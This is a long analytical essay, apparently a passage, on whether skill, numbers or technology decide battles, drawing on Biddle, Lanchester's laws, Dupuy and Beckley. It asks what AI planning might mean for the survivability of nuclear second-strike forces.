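# Skill versus numbers and technology in deciding battles, and what this implies for AI and nuclear forces

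## The question and its terms

Scholars of war disagree about why one army beats another. Some think the side with more soldiers, more weapons or a bigger economy wins. Others emphasize the quality of the equipment, and others how well each side uses what it has. The dispute matters because governments buy forces and decide on wars partly by estimating how a fight would go, and the estimates have often been bad. Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2006, first published in 2004) is the best-known case for the importance of skill. In it, he recalls the casualty forecasts that American experts made before the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Even the most accurate forecast predicted over twice as many casualties as there turned out to be, and the second most accurate predicted six times as many. Most were more than ten times too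 high, and some official projections were over 200 times too high.

This old argument now applies to artificial intelligence. If AI could plan and decide better than any human staff, a state that had it might win with forces that would otherwise lose. The size of this advantage depends on how much skill can achieve without more or better equipment. The hardest case is an opponent's nuclear arsenal, which its owner has arranged so that nobody can find and destroy all of it.

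### Numbers, technology and force employment

Biddle sorted the existing theories of victory into three families, which the military historian Shawn Woodford summarises in the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016). In the first family, victory depends on numbers, or material preponderance, which means having more soldiers, weapons, money or industrial output than the opponent. Some of these theories compare gross totals, while others compare troops per kilometre of front or adjust the count for quality. The 3-to-1 rule, that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to succeed, comes from this way of thinking. So does a common account that the Allies won the Second World War because their factories built more tanks, aircraft and ships than those of Germany and Japan.

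Explanations from technology come in two versions. One concerns the general state of weaponry, whoever owns it. The machine gun, for example, favoured defenders everywhere, and the tank later restored some of the attackers' advantage. The other version compares two opponents weapon by weapon, so a tank that can hit its target at three kilometres should beat one that can do so only at two. Woodford places Lanchester's equations here. These formulas for how fast two forces wear each other down use the size of each force as well as its hitting power, so the first two families of explanation, numbers and technology, overlap.

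The third family is force employment: the doctrine, tactics and operational methods by which an armed force uses its people and equipment. For example, an infantry company crossing a field under fire can walk upright in a line, or it can move in small groups from ditch to ditch while some of its soldiers shoot at the defenders to keep their heads down. With the same rifles, far more soldiers will reach the other side the second way. By 1918, armies had developed such methods into what Biddle calls the modern system. Woodford's description of the family also includes experience, morale and leadership. Biddle deliberately studies only the methods because he thinks broad assessments of everything intangible have lacked rigour.

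Kugler (2005), in a review of *Military Power*, took the argument to be that force employment matters as much as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their technology. In his first chapter, Biddle goes further and ranks it above both as an explanation of twentieth-century warfare. He still thinks equipment matters, but holds that its value depends on the user. Superior numbers, likewise, may decide a battle or count for almost nothing, depending on how the two sides fight. Anyone who judges armies by equipment alone will therefore overrate one like Iraq's in 1991, which was well equipped but badly handled, and underrate one like North Vietnam's between 1965 and 1972.

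Economists call one input a substitute for another if more of it makes up for less of the other, and a complement if it is worth more when the other is plentiful. Skill can substitute for equipment, as when a well-trained crew in an old tank beats a poorly trained crew in a new one. It can also complement equipment, if the well-trained crew would gain more from the new tank than the poorly trained crew would. Whether better decisions could replace missing satellites and missiles is a question about substitution, so evidence that skill and equipment work well together does not answer it.

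None of the three families has a strong record. Woodford reports that nobody has found empirical support for the 3-to-1 rule or Lanchester's equations, and that predictions based on force employment have also done poorly. Skill is also hard to measure. Builders of combat models tend to leave it out or treat it as a constant, and Biddle found no dataset that recorded it, so his statistical tests rely on indirect indicators. This makes it tempting to credit skill with whatever numbers and technology fail to explain, which is easy to do after a battle but does little to help predict one.

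### Measures of success

People disagree partly because they are explaining different outcomes. These include who wins a war, who wins a battle, how much ground changes hands in a battle, how long that takes, and what share of its force each side loses. Biddle sets aside the outcomes of wars, since a weak but determined state can beat a strong one that cares less about the result. He studies operations, which are series of connected battles fought under a single plan, such as the German drive through France to the Channel in 1940. He judges an operation by the forces each side destroys and preserves, the ground it takes or holds, and the time it needs.

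These measures often conflict. Suppose that 10,000 soldiers attack a ridge held by 4,000. After three days the attackers hold the ridge but have suffered 3,000 casualties, while the defenders have suffered 800 and withdrawn to the next ridge. The attackers have won if success is measured by ground gained. But their loss rate, meaning casualties as a share of the force engaged, is 30 per cent against the defenders' 20 per cent, and they have suffered nearly four casualties for every one they inflicted. If the attackers planned to take the ridge within a day, so that tanks could pass through before the enemy's reserves arrived, they also took too long.

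How a government should score such a fight depends on its goals. Biddle observes that some states would bomb an opponent for months to spare their own ground troops, while others would invade at once and accept heavier casualties for a shorter war. He concludes that no single quantity called "military capability" can fit every conflict.

The choice of measure also affects which of the three families seems most important. A large economy may decide a five-year war by replacing the army's losses, yet barely change the loss rate in any given battle. Skill may lower a small country's loss rate in every battle and still leave it exhausted by the war. Evidence that skill reduces casualties is therefore not enough to show that it wins wars, and a correlation between wealth and victory in war is little help in predicting which side will do better in the next battle.

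### What a nuclear force consists of

The most important measure of a nuclear force is how much of it would survive an attack. In a March 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani defined second-strike capability as a state's capacity to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. A disarming strike is an attack meant to remove that capacity. To succeed, it must destroy so much of the arsenal that the victim cannot retaliate at a level the attacker would find unacceptable. That level depends on the attacker's judgment and may change, since a leader who expects to be attacked anyway might accept losses that would be unthinkable in peacetime.

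The larger nuclear powers spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three of them from the attacker's side:

- Silos are hardened underground shafts, each holding a missile. The attacker knows where they are but needs almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon, to be sure of destroying one. Silos also react faster than any other launcher.
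- Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry, raise and fire a missile, often called TELs, for transporter erector launchers. China and Russia have them, while the United States, Britain and France do not. They can disperse in a crisis. A launcher is easy to destroy for anyone who has its accurate and current position, and very hard to follow for long enough to get that.
- Submarines carrying ballistic missiles are extremely stealthy at sea, and vulnerable once an enemy detects them.

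Bombers are the remaining part. They are exposed on their airfields, which the enemy can locate in advance, so their safety depends on moving to other bases or taking off before an attack arrives.

According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review of work on nuclear vulnerability, arsenals have historically depended on hardening, concealment and redundancy to survive. Movement strengthens concealment because it makes information about a launcher's location out of date. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can move up to 20 kilometres during a missile's thirty-minute flight. The attacker needs to know where the launcher will be when the warhead lands, so a photograph taken hours earlier may not help.

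The attacker also has to deal with every part of the force at nearly the same time. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes this point about silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines, and names one alternative, cutting off the leaders and communications that would order the retaliation. Pimpale adds that missile defence could stop some of the surviving missiles, but that the attacker also faces launch on warning, the practice of firing back when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Destroying nine tenths of an opponent's tanks wins a battle, but the remaining tenth of a nuclear arsenal may still destroy several of the attacker's cities.

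Lieber and Press (2017) note in *The New Era of Counterforce* that for most of the nuclear age the superpowers' arsenals were large and dispersed, and people considered them easy to hide and protect. Lieber and Press think this confidence is out of date, chiefly because missiles have become more accurate and sensors have improved. Both are changes in equipment, so their argument does not depend on commanders being more skilled than they were in 1980.

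### The scope of Biddle's theory

Biddle's theory covers operations to control territory in mid- to high-intensity land warfare, meaning regional wars such as those between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and conventional wars between great powers. He leaves out guerrilla warfare, nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, war at sea, and the bombing of civilian targets. He chose this scope partly because 40 of the 46 twentieth-century interstate wars in the Correlates of War, a standard dataset, were mainly conventional fights between armed forces on land.

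Biddle calls this type of fighting "counterforce", meaning any violence directed at military forces rather than civilians. Writers on nuclear strategy use the word more narrowly, for strikes on nuclear weapons.

Applying his theory to nuclear forces is therefore an extrapolation. Biddle does say that one must understand conventional operations before assessing weapons of mass destruction. For example, armies facing such weapons would spread out, so one needs to know how dispersion affects fighting in general. But that remark is about troops trying to survive on a nuclear battlefield, not about an attempt to eliminate an arsenal. The idea most likely to carry over is exposure, the share of a force that the enemy can see and hit at a given moment. A mobile launcher in a tunnel reduces its exposure, as does an infantryman in a ditch. However, a commander in a land campaign can correct mistakes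 and benefit from partial success, while a disarming strike leaves very little room for either. If the theory does carry over, it also applies to both sides, since the arsenal's owner can employ forces skilfully too.

### Three things AI might supply

Claims that AI will upset the nuclear balance often don't distinguish between the kinds of help AI could provide. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), treats faster science, sharper situational awareness and better planning as separate capabilities. Roughly the same division works for nuclear forces.

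Faster science leads to new equipment. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. In his illustration, a defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile is at a disadvantage, but gains the advantage if AI brings the interceptor's cost down to $100,000. A state with that advantage could afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that are too expensive today. In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. A decade later, the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old pace, and the last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. They say that nobody can yet estimate the real effect with any confidence.

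AI might instead extract more information from data that a state already collects. Without any new sensor, a program might pick a submarine's faint magnetic trace out of the background noise, or combine several weak signals into a usable one. Pruet and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could work out secrets from facts that nobody protects.

The remaining kind of help is judgment, meaning decisions about where to look, what to strike, when, in what order and how to deceive, with sensors and weapons held fixed. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, give an example from Britain's air defence in the Second World War. Ground controllers directing fighters towards German bombers adopted a simple rule called the Tizzy angle. The controller drew a line on the map between fighter and bomber, measured the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and sent the fighter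 off at the same angle on its own side. The line and the two courses formed a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft of similar speed would reach the tip together. Grossman and Goldman report that the rule, used with the same fighters and radar as before, raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent and saved several minutes in setting a course.

This is a very clear case of better judgment, but Grossman and Goldman give no interception rate for the period before the rule, so the size of the gain is unclear. The 90 per cent rate also applied when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude. The rule helped them use a bomber's position once they had it, but it couldn't help them intercept a bomber that the radar had missed.

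Planning further ahead than the opponent would also count as judgment. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, which are moves that look attractive to anyone who can't see enough steps beyond them. They suggest that a side with deeper machine planning could set traps the other side could not avoid. This argument is so far theoretical, and both sides may have such planners. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, lists hiding versus finding among the contests that AI could affect. A planner that is good at guessing where launchers hide should also help choose hiding places.

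Judgment and information sometimes overlap. Recognising a launcher in a satellite photograph is extraction and deciding which valley to photograph next is judgment, but a good decision draws on everything earlier photographs revealed. A state with a long lead in AI would probably get some of all three kinds of help. What judgment could do alone still matters, because rivals can detect the other two more easily. Satellites take years to build and their launches are visible, while a software update might improve the plan for using existing satellites without outsiders knowing.

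## Numbers and wealth as explanations of victory

A larger army should have an advantage because it has more people shooting and can lose more of them before it has to stop fighting. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, put this into equations during the First World War, and analysts still use them to estimate how much better a small force must be to beat a large one. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives the equations and works through several cases in which they fail.

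### The square law

Call the two sides A and B, and let the same letters stand for the number of units each side has left, whether soldiers, tanks or aircraft. Let a be the number of enemy units that one of A's units destroys in an hour, and b the number that one of B's units destroys. These figures measure individual lethality. If every unit can see and fire at the enemy, a side's hourly losses equal the number of enemy units times their lethality:

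dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The left-hand side of each equation is the hourly change in a side's numbers, and the minus sign means that the numbers fall. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives dA/dB = bB/aA, or aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides, which amounts to adding up the small losses from the start of the battle onwards, gives the square law:

aA² − bB² = constant

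The value of aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle. If A ran out of units first, that value would be negative. A therefore wins if aA² exceeds bB² at the start, so a side's fighting strength is its lethality times the square of its numbers.

Suppose that A has 300 units and B has 100, and that each of A's units destroys 0.01 enemy units an hour while each of B's destroys b. The two sides are evenly matched when b × 100² equals 0.01 × 300², which makes b 0.09, nine times A's lethality. At that rate, B's 100 units at first destroy 9 of A's an hour and A's 300 destroy 3 of B's, so each side loses 3 per cent of its force. B needs a factor of three because it must inflict three times as many losses to do the same proportional damage, and another factor of three because it has only a third as many units. If B's units are only six times as lethal as A's, B loses them all while A still has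 173. If they are twelve times as lethal, B wins with 50 left.

MacKay concludes that the larger side should bring all its units into contact as quickly as possible, and that the smaller, better side should try to prevent this. In the sixfold case, if B can catch A's 300 units in three separate groups of 100 and fight them one after another, B destroys all three groups and has about 71 units left. Splitting a force into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its fighting strength by N. B wins with the same units and weapons it had in the battle it lost, because it chooses when and where to fight.

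### The linear law

The square law holds only if every unit can fire at any enemy unit and moves to a new target as soon as it destroys the last one. Lethality must also stay constant, and nobody may hide, retreat or arrive late. The first condition fails in hand-to-hand fighting, because only the people at the point of contact can strike, and those waiting behind them don't add to the rate of killing. It also fails when artillery gunners know which area the enemy occupies but can't see where each unit is, so they hit more when the area is crowded. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies a linear law to both cases and the square law only to direct fire.

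For the artillery case, let P be the area over which A's units are spread and Q the area over which B's are spread. Each side's losses now depend on how many enemy guns are firing and on how densely its own units are packed:

dA/dt = −bBA/P and dB/dt = −aAB/Q

The product of A and B appears in both equations, so it cancels when one divides them. Integrating what remains gives the linear law:

aA/Q − bB/P = constant

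Fighting strength is now lethality times numbers, divided by the area over which the enemy has spread out. If both sides occupy equal areas, a side outnumbered 3 to 1 needs only a threefold advantage in lethality to break even. If lethality is equal, it can break even by spreading its units over three times the enemy's area. Dispersion is one of the methods in Biddle's modern system, and here it helps as much as tripling the size of the force.

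MacKay also describes a battle in which both sides aim their fire and the square law still fails. The larger side is so crowded that its opponent always has plenty of targets, but it cannot use all its own units at once. Suppose that only one of A's 300 units can engage each of B's 100 at a time, and that B again has a sixfold advantage. By the time B is down to 50 units, A is down to about 110. B's advantage is then enough to win, even if all of A's remaining units can fire from then on. MacKay warns that in other cases the smaller side may win this opening phase and still lose the battle.

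### How well the laws fit real battles

Researchers have tested Lanchester's equations on Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and the 1943 tank battle at Kursk. MacKay reports a poor fit and suggests this is because battles with good daily figures tend to be strings of small, separate engagements, which don't meet Lanchester's conditions. A battle that did meet them would be a continuous slaughter in which nobody kept good records.

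One response has been to estimate the formula's exponents from battle data. In Jerome Bracken's version, a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to a power p and on its own numbers raised to a power q. Fighting strength is then lethality times numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. This exponent is 2 for the square law (p = 1, q = 0) and 1 for the artillery version of the linear law (p = q = 1). Fits to different battles have produced such varied values that MacKay thinks this kind of model is of little use for predicting any particular battle.

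MacKay cites Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which suggests values of 0.45 for p and 0.75 for q, giving an exponent of 0.7. A side outnumbered 3 to 1 would then need to be only about 2.2 times as lethal to break even, compared with nine times under the square law. These values also mean that an army's losses grow faster with its own size than with the enemy's, perhaps because a larger army offers more targets.

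The gap between 2.2 and nine shows how much any estimate of the value of numerical superiority depends on the formula used. Combat modellers call the underlying difficulty the "base of sand" problem. The Dupuy Institute explains that modellers have very little empirical knowledge of how combat works, however elaborate their simulations.

### German jets and American Mustangs

A report by Burdette and six colleagues at RAND applies the square law to a 1945 matchup between Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, and the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND team put the jet's advantage in lethality at roughly 9 to 1, so three times as many Mustangs as jets would have offset it. The team also thinks that 9 to 1 is probably about the largest advantage in quality that anyone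 could hold over a sophisticated opponent.

By April 1944, before the jets entered service, the Americans outnumbered Germany's conventional fighters by six or eight to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Coming of the German Jets*. Under the square law, each fighter on the smaller side would need to be 36 to 64 times as lethal as an opposing fighter to offset those odds.

RAND is interested in future pilotless aircraft. In its example, 300 highly capable autonomous jets, each with the same ninefold advantage, meet 950 simpler drones. The jets are worth 900 drones under the square law, so the drones win, with about 300 left. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If each jet in the example cost 4.7 times as much as each drone, the drone fleet would also be about a third cheaper,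 whereas in the past a side that relied on mass usually had to spend more in total.

All of this assumes that air combat obeys the square law, but Horwood, MacKay and Price argue from the data of several air campaigns that it does not. They find that attack and defence follow different patterns, and that theorists have missed this by stressing the offensive and the concentration of force. Under a linear law, the 300 jets would be worth 2,700 drones and would destroy all 950 while losing about 106 of their own. RAND's figures therefore follow from assuming the square law, and are not evidence that numbers alone would have beaten the Me 262.

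Lethality also depends on the pilots. *The Ace Paradox* (MacKay, Strong and Wood, 2026) starts from the fact that the air forces with by far the highest-scoring aces lost the Second World War's battle of attrition. The Luftwaffe had a slowly shrinking group of experts and replaced its losses with poorly trained novices, few of whom lived long enough to become experts. The Allies routinely moved their aces into training posts, so those aces shot down fewer aircraft but the novices they taught were better. In Lanchester's equations, a mixed force has the average lethality of its members, so a few brilliant pilots cannot make up for many bad ones.

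### The three-to-one rule

The usual argument for the 3-to-1 rule is that defenders shoot from cover at people who have to move in the open. In Lanchester's terms, a break-even point of 3 to 1 means that cover makes each defender nine times as effective as an attacker under the square law, or three times as effective under the linear law. At the break-even point, both sides fight until nobody is left. An attacker facing the same ninefold advantage would need odds of about 4 to 1 to finish with two thirds of the force intact.

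What to count is also in dispute. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), observe that most versions of the rule are vague about this. Many refer to "combat power" instead of troops without explaining how to measure it. One common method scores each weapon and adds up the scores. If a tank is worth 30 soldiers, a force of 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks becomes 1,600 units. MacKay points out that putting this total into the square law mistakenly squares the quality of the tanks as well as their number. The correct calculation uses 1,020 units at their average effectiveness, and the mistaken one overstates the force's strength by 57 per cent.

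The ratio of forces can vary greatly depending on whether one counts them across the whole front or only where the attacker tries to break through. In the late 1980s two American political scientists, John Mearsheimer and Joshua Epstein, argued over how well the 3 to 1 rule could predict whether NATO would stop a Soviet attack. Mearsheimer defended it as a rule of thumb for breakthrough points, while Epstein pointed to attackers who had won with less. Suppose an attacker with twelve divisions faces ten sectors, each defended by one division. The attacker can leave one division in each of nine sectors and put three into the tenth, which gives odds of 3 to 1 there and 1.2 to 1 overall. Whether this works depends on hiding the concentration until it is too late for the defender to respond with reserves.

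### National resources as predictors

Political scientists who study wars usually measure the power of whole countries, most often with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). As *The Balance of Power and War* explains, the index is based on a country's share of the world total for six things: military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. Scores range from 0, for a country with none of these totals, to 1, for a country with all of them.

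In the first chapter of *Military Power*, Biddle judged that the standard measures of capability predict military outcomes no better than coin flips. The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) reaches the same conclusion about material resources as predictors of victory in battle. This is a weak record for measures on which so much research depends, but it does not mean that resources are useless. Governments can see some of these figures too, and a state facing hopeless odds will often give way without fighting, so the wars that do occur include an unusual number in which the side with fewer resources had some other advantage. National totals also include soldiers and factories that a country never commits to the war.

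The indices may also measure the wrong kind of wealth. CINC counts every inhabitant of a large, poor country toward its power, including those who produce barely enough to live on. An alternative that Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020 subtracts the cost of keeping the population alive from a country's output. If two countries each produce $1 trillion a year and subsistence costs $600 a person, a country of a billion people has $400 billion left for other uses, while one of 50 million has $970 billion.

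### Dupuy's estimates of combat effectiveness

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American army colonel, tried to measure skill in battle numerically. His Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) collected figures on hundreds of battles. In its study of the Italian campaign of 1943 and 1944, HERO judged who had won each engagement by casualties, distance advanced and a subjective estimate of how much of his objective the commander had achieved (Dupuy Institute, 2018). Dupuy scored each side's weapons for lethality, adjusted the scores for terrain and other circumstances, and compared the predicted result with the real one. He attributed the difference to the combat effectiveness of the troops.

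Dupuy concluded that German ground forces in 1943 and 1944 were about 20 per cent more effective than the American and British forces they fought. By this estimate, 100 German soldiers were worth about 120 of their opponents, an advantage far too small to overcome odds of 3 to 1. He estimated that Israeli forces were roughly twice as effective as their Arab opponents in 1967 and 1973. These estimates also include the effects of anything Dupuy left out or scored wrongly.

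### Education, coups and culture

Biddle and Long used a corrected version of HERO's data to ask which traits of a country make its army effective. They began with 419 battles fought since 1900, removed duplicates to leave 381, and analyzed the 223 that had complete enough information. They measured success by the loss exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. This ratio can vary widely even among winners. The Soviet Union won its war against Finland in 1939–40 with a ratio above five, while the United States won in 1991 with a ratio below 0.03.

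They first tried to explain the ratio with troop numbers, the prevalence of tanks, aircraft and artillery, and how democratic each side was. These factors accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation. Democratic attackers did somewhat better, and none of the material factors had a statistically significant effect. Biddle and Long then added three further traits:

- Human capital, measured by years of schooling per head in each country before the war.
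- Civil-military relations, measured by whether one side had suffered more coups than the other in the previous five years. Rulers who fear a coup often promote officers for loyalty, move commanders around and restrict communication between units, all of which make an army worse at fighting.
- Culture, for which they used the most common religion in each country as a very rough indicator.

The share of variation explained rose to 42 per cent. Attackers from better-educated countries lost fewer soldiers for each defender lost, and those from countries with more coups lost more. Democracy now appeared to make armies slightly worse. Biddle and Long infer that democracies had seemed effective because they tend to have educated populations and obedient armies.

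Without the cultural indicators, this explanatory power fell from 42 to 8 per cent, and education was no longer significant, although coups still were. The two most important cultural indicators covered very few countries. One compared the United States with Japan and North Korea, and the other compared Israel with its Arab opponents. Biddle and Long accept that something else about these states could be responsible. The sample is also narrow. The 381 battles come from only 18 of the century's 46 interstate wars, and 85 per cent of them involve the United States, Israel or Germany.

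Biddle and Long found only a weak link between numbers and the exchange ratio, which is evidence against the square law but leaves open whether numbers decide battles. Under the square law, a larger attacking force should lose fewer soldiers for each defender it kills. Under the linear law, the exchange ratio doesn't depend on numbers, and the larger army wins because it still has soldiers when the enemy has run out. Biddle and Long say that a large army might outlast an opponent it cannot outfight, though with heavy losses. They also cite studies by Desch and by Rotte and Schmidt that used victory or defeat as the outcome and found a greater role for material superiority. Commanders also tend to send more troops against positions they expect to be difficult, which would hide some of the benefit of numbers.

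### Beckley's case for economic development

Michael Beckley, a political scientist then at Columbia University, reanalyzed the same 381 battles in 2010 and added income per head, which Biddle and Long had not included. The Wilson Quarterly reports that income was the best single predictor of success. Once Beckley held it constant, Western culture and the other non-material traits no longer explained differences in military power, and democracy seemed to be a substantial handicap. In his view, economic development combines technology, infrastructure and human capital, and a poor country cannot make up for lacking them by spending more on its army.

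If Beckley is right, skill depends largely on a country's wealth per person rather than its total output. That would explain why the usual indices predict victory so poorly and why small, rich countries can beat large, poor ones. It would also make skill hard to acquire without becoming richer, since a government can buy tanks in a year but needs decades to educate a population.

The battle data cannot show whether income or the other traits matter more, because high income and those traits so often occur together. Israel was both richer than its Arab opponents and culturally different from them, as was the United States when it fought Japan and North Korea. Dupuy's estimates offer a partial check. Germany was richer per head than the Soviet Union and fought more effectively, as Beckley would expect. But Dupuy also rated German soldiers above those of Britain and the United States, which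 were richer per head than Germany. Beckley acknowledges the best-known exception, Vietnam, but it hardly figures in the statistics because the data include only one battle from that war, and the record of that battle is incomplete.

Income per head also reflects both better soldiers and better equipment. HERO's data include the number of tanks each side had but not the models, so a rich army's success might come from newer tanks, better crews or both. Biddle and Long assume that education and stable civil-military relations help by allowing armies to use better doctrine and tactics, but they had no direct measure of doctrine or tactics. Their results and Beckley's show that gross resources are a poor guide to how well an army will fight, but can't show how a poor army would do using a rich army's methods, since that requires evidence about the methods.

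## The modern system: how methods of fighting reduce losses to firepower

By 1914, soldiers who crossed open ground in groups against modern weapons rarely reached the other side. Troops walking at 5 kilometres an hour take about three and a half minutes to cover 300 metres. In that time, a machine gun firing 500 times a minute can fire about 1,800 rounds, and its crew sits behind earth while the attackers stand upright. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army suffered more than 57,000 casualties.

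Commanders first tried to solve the problem with more shells. A week of bombardment could wreck a trench system, but it also gave away where the attack would come and broke up the ground that the attackers' guns and supplies had to cross. Enough machine guns usually survived to stop the infantry. Attackers who did take the first trenches were on foot and out of contact with their own artillery, while the defenders' reserves arrived by train.

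The armies on the Western Front found a better answer to firepower, the modern system, by trial and error, and by 1918 they had settled on much the same methods. Stephen Biddle argues in the *Introduction* to his book that changes in weapons since then have only increased the range at which exposure can be fatal, and that troops who use the methods thoroughly can still survive.

### Crossing and holding ground under fire

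Cover blocks fire, and concealment blocks observation. A ditch can provide both, while a hedge hides a soldier without stopping a bullet. Attackers who use them have to follow the terrain, so an advance of 300 metres may turn into 600 metres of crawling and take an hour. They also see less of the enemy and of each other. Defenders dig in and camouflage their positions, then hold their fire until the attackers are close, because the first shot reveals where they are. Untrained troops find this very hard.

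Dispersion means spreading out so that each shell or burst of fire hits fewer people. Suppose a shell hits everyone within 20 metres, an area of about 1,250 square metres. If 100 soldiers are packed into 5,000 square metres, it will hit about 25 of them. If they spread over 50,000 square metres, it will hit two or three. Spreading out also lets them use small pieces of cover that could not shelter a whole company. But an officer can't shout orders across ten times the area, and frightened soldiers who feel alone are more likely to stay where they are.

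Suppression keeps an enemy weapon from firing for a time without necessarily destroying it. If 80 soldiers in a company of 120 shoot at a trench, the defenders have to duck, and the other 40 can run to the next bank. The groups then change roles. Most of the company is lying still at any moment, so the advance is slow and uses a lot of ammunition. Artillery can suppress defenders on a larger scale. In the creeping barrage of the First World War, shellfire moved forward ahead of the infantry, often at about 100 yards every four minutes, or 1.4 kilometres an hour. The infantry had to keep pace with the barrage to reach the defenders before they came back up from their dugouts, without walking into their own side's shells.

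These methods only work if a battalion can split into small groups that choose their own routes and take advantage of whatever gaps they find, which Biddle calls small-unit independent manoeuvre. Each group can then use the folds in the ground and the walls in front of it for cover. Commanders lose some control because they no longer know exactly where everyone is, and sergeants have to make decisions that officers once made. An army needs years to train enough people who can do this.

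Combined arms means using different weapons together so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. A tank can destroy a machine gun, but its crew sees poorly and may not notice an anti-tank gun behind a hedge. Infantry can find that gun and artillery can suppress it. Combining weapons also leaves the enemy without a safe response, since soldiers who lie flat to survive shelling can't aim at tanks. Defenders do the same when they place mines where their anti-tank guns can hit the vehicles that stop. However, a combined force can move only as fast as its slowest part, and units that have never trained together tend to get in each other's way.

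### Depth, reserves and concentration

The remaining methods concern how whole armies are arranged. A defence in depth extends many kilometres from front to rear, so the opening bombardment cannot reach most of the defenders, and the attackers have to fight through one position after another as they tire and outrun their artillery. From October 1915, German instructions were to build at least two positions, far enough apart that the enemy would need a separate operation to attack each. But a thinly held front gives way, so the defender loses ground on the first day and has to win it back. A small country, or one with a city near the border, may be unwilling to accept this.

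Reserves are troops the commander keeps out of the early fighting. They wait beyond the range of most enemy weapons until it is clear where the main attack is, then move there to block it or counterattack. Until then they contribute nothing at the front. They also have to travel, sometimes under air attack, and a commander who sends them to the wrong place may be unable to correct the mistake.

Attackers can choose where to fight, so they can mass troops on a short stretch of front and accept weakness elsewhere, which Biddle calls differential concentration. Massing troops means giving up some dispersion, and crowded assembly areas are excellent targets, so attackers have to hide their preparations or finish them quickly. If they get through the whole defended zone before the defender's reserves arrive, they can destroy the headquarters, supply dumps and guns behind it. Biddle considers such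 breakthroughs rare but uniquely valuable, because an attacker can gain a lot of ground quickly with few losses. A more cautious attacker seizes a limited strip of ground and fortifies it before attacking again, a method known as bite and hold.

Some governments dislike the modern system for reasons unrelated to battle. Biddle points out that junior officers used to acting on their own may worry an authoritarian ruler, and that reserves trained to counterattack can look like an invasion force to neighbouring states. Class and ethnic divisions make it harder for officers to trust their subordinates, and conscripts who serve only briefly leave before they have learned enough. These obstacles help explain why some armies have not adopted methods known since 1918, but Biddle does not have a full theory of which states will overcome the obstacles.

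### Better weapons and larger numbers

Biddle expects deadlier weapons to widen the gap between armies that have mastered the system and those that haven't. A more accurate gun makes a big difference against people standing in a field, but little against people the gunner can't see. When both sides are skilled, he expects losses and gains of ground to have changed surprisingly little since 1918. He doesn't think any generation of weapons has inherently favoured attackers or defenders.

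He claims that an army has to survive long enough to use its numbers. If defenders destroy a division crossing a field in the open, they will probably destroy a second division sent the same way. If most of the first division's soldiers get across alive, the second can carry on the attack from there.

Skill does not always win, however. Lawyers, Guns & Money's blog post *Biddle* (2006) corrects a reviewer who had summarized the book as saying that it does. The post notes that Biddle accepts that numbers and technology can overwhelm more skillful use of forces in some cases. For example, he thinks the coalition's advanced technology would probably have won the 1991 Gulf War regardless of how the two sides had fought.

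### The formal model in simplified form

Biddle's appendix turns these arguments into equations. Their inputs include the troop strength of each side, the speed and width of the attack, the speed of the defender's reserves, and the share of each force that is exposed. From these and the quality of the weapons, the model calculates casualties, ground gained and the time taken. A formula much simpler than his own shows how the main factors combine:

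attacker's loss rate = (D ÷ A) × T × E

A is the number of attackers, and D is the number of defenders they meet on their way through. T is technology, measured here as the number of attackers each defender would hit if every attacker were in the open. E is the attackers' exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose that 10,000 attackers meet 1,000 defenders and that T is 8. If the attackers are fully exposed (E = 1), they lose 80 per cent of their force. If good methods reduce their exposure to a tenth, they lose 8 per cent. If better weapons then double T to 16, the skilled force's losses rise to 16 per cent. The exposed force's calculated losses rise to 160 per cent, so it is wiped out before it has met two thirds of the defenders. It would need 100,000 soldiers to reduce its losses to 16 per cent without changing its methods. Even this calculation overstates the benefit of numbers, because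 a force ten times the size on the same front would be more crowded, and most of it would have to wait to fight.

The attackers break through if they cross the defended zone before enough reserves arrive to stop them. If the zone is 6 kilometres deep and a careful advance covers half a kilometre an hour, crossing takes 12 hours, which is too long if the reserves arrive in 10. At twice the speed the attackers would cross in 6 hours, but they would have less time to use cover or wait for suppressing fire. If this raised their exposure from a tenth to four tenths, their losses at the original level of technology would rise from 8 to 32 per cent. The defender can respond by spreading the same troops over a depth of 12 kilometres. The faster attack then also takes 12 hours, so the attackers suffer the extra losses and still fail to break through.

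Each side's best plan therefore depends on the other's. Biddle looks for what game theorists call a saddle point, a pair of plans where neither side could do better by changing only its own. An army that departs from its best plan may waste an advantage in numbers or weapons that seemed decisive.

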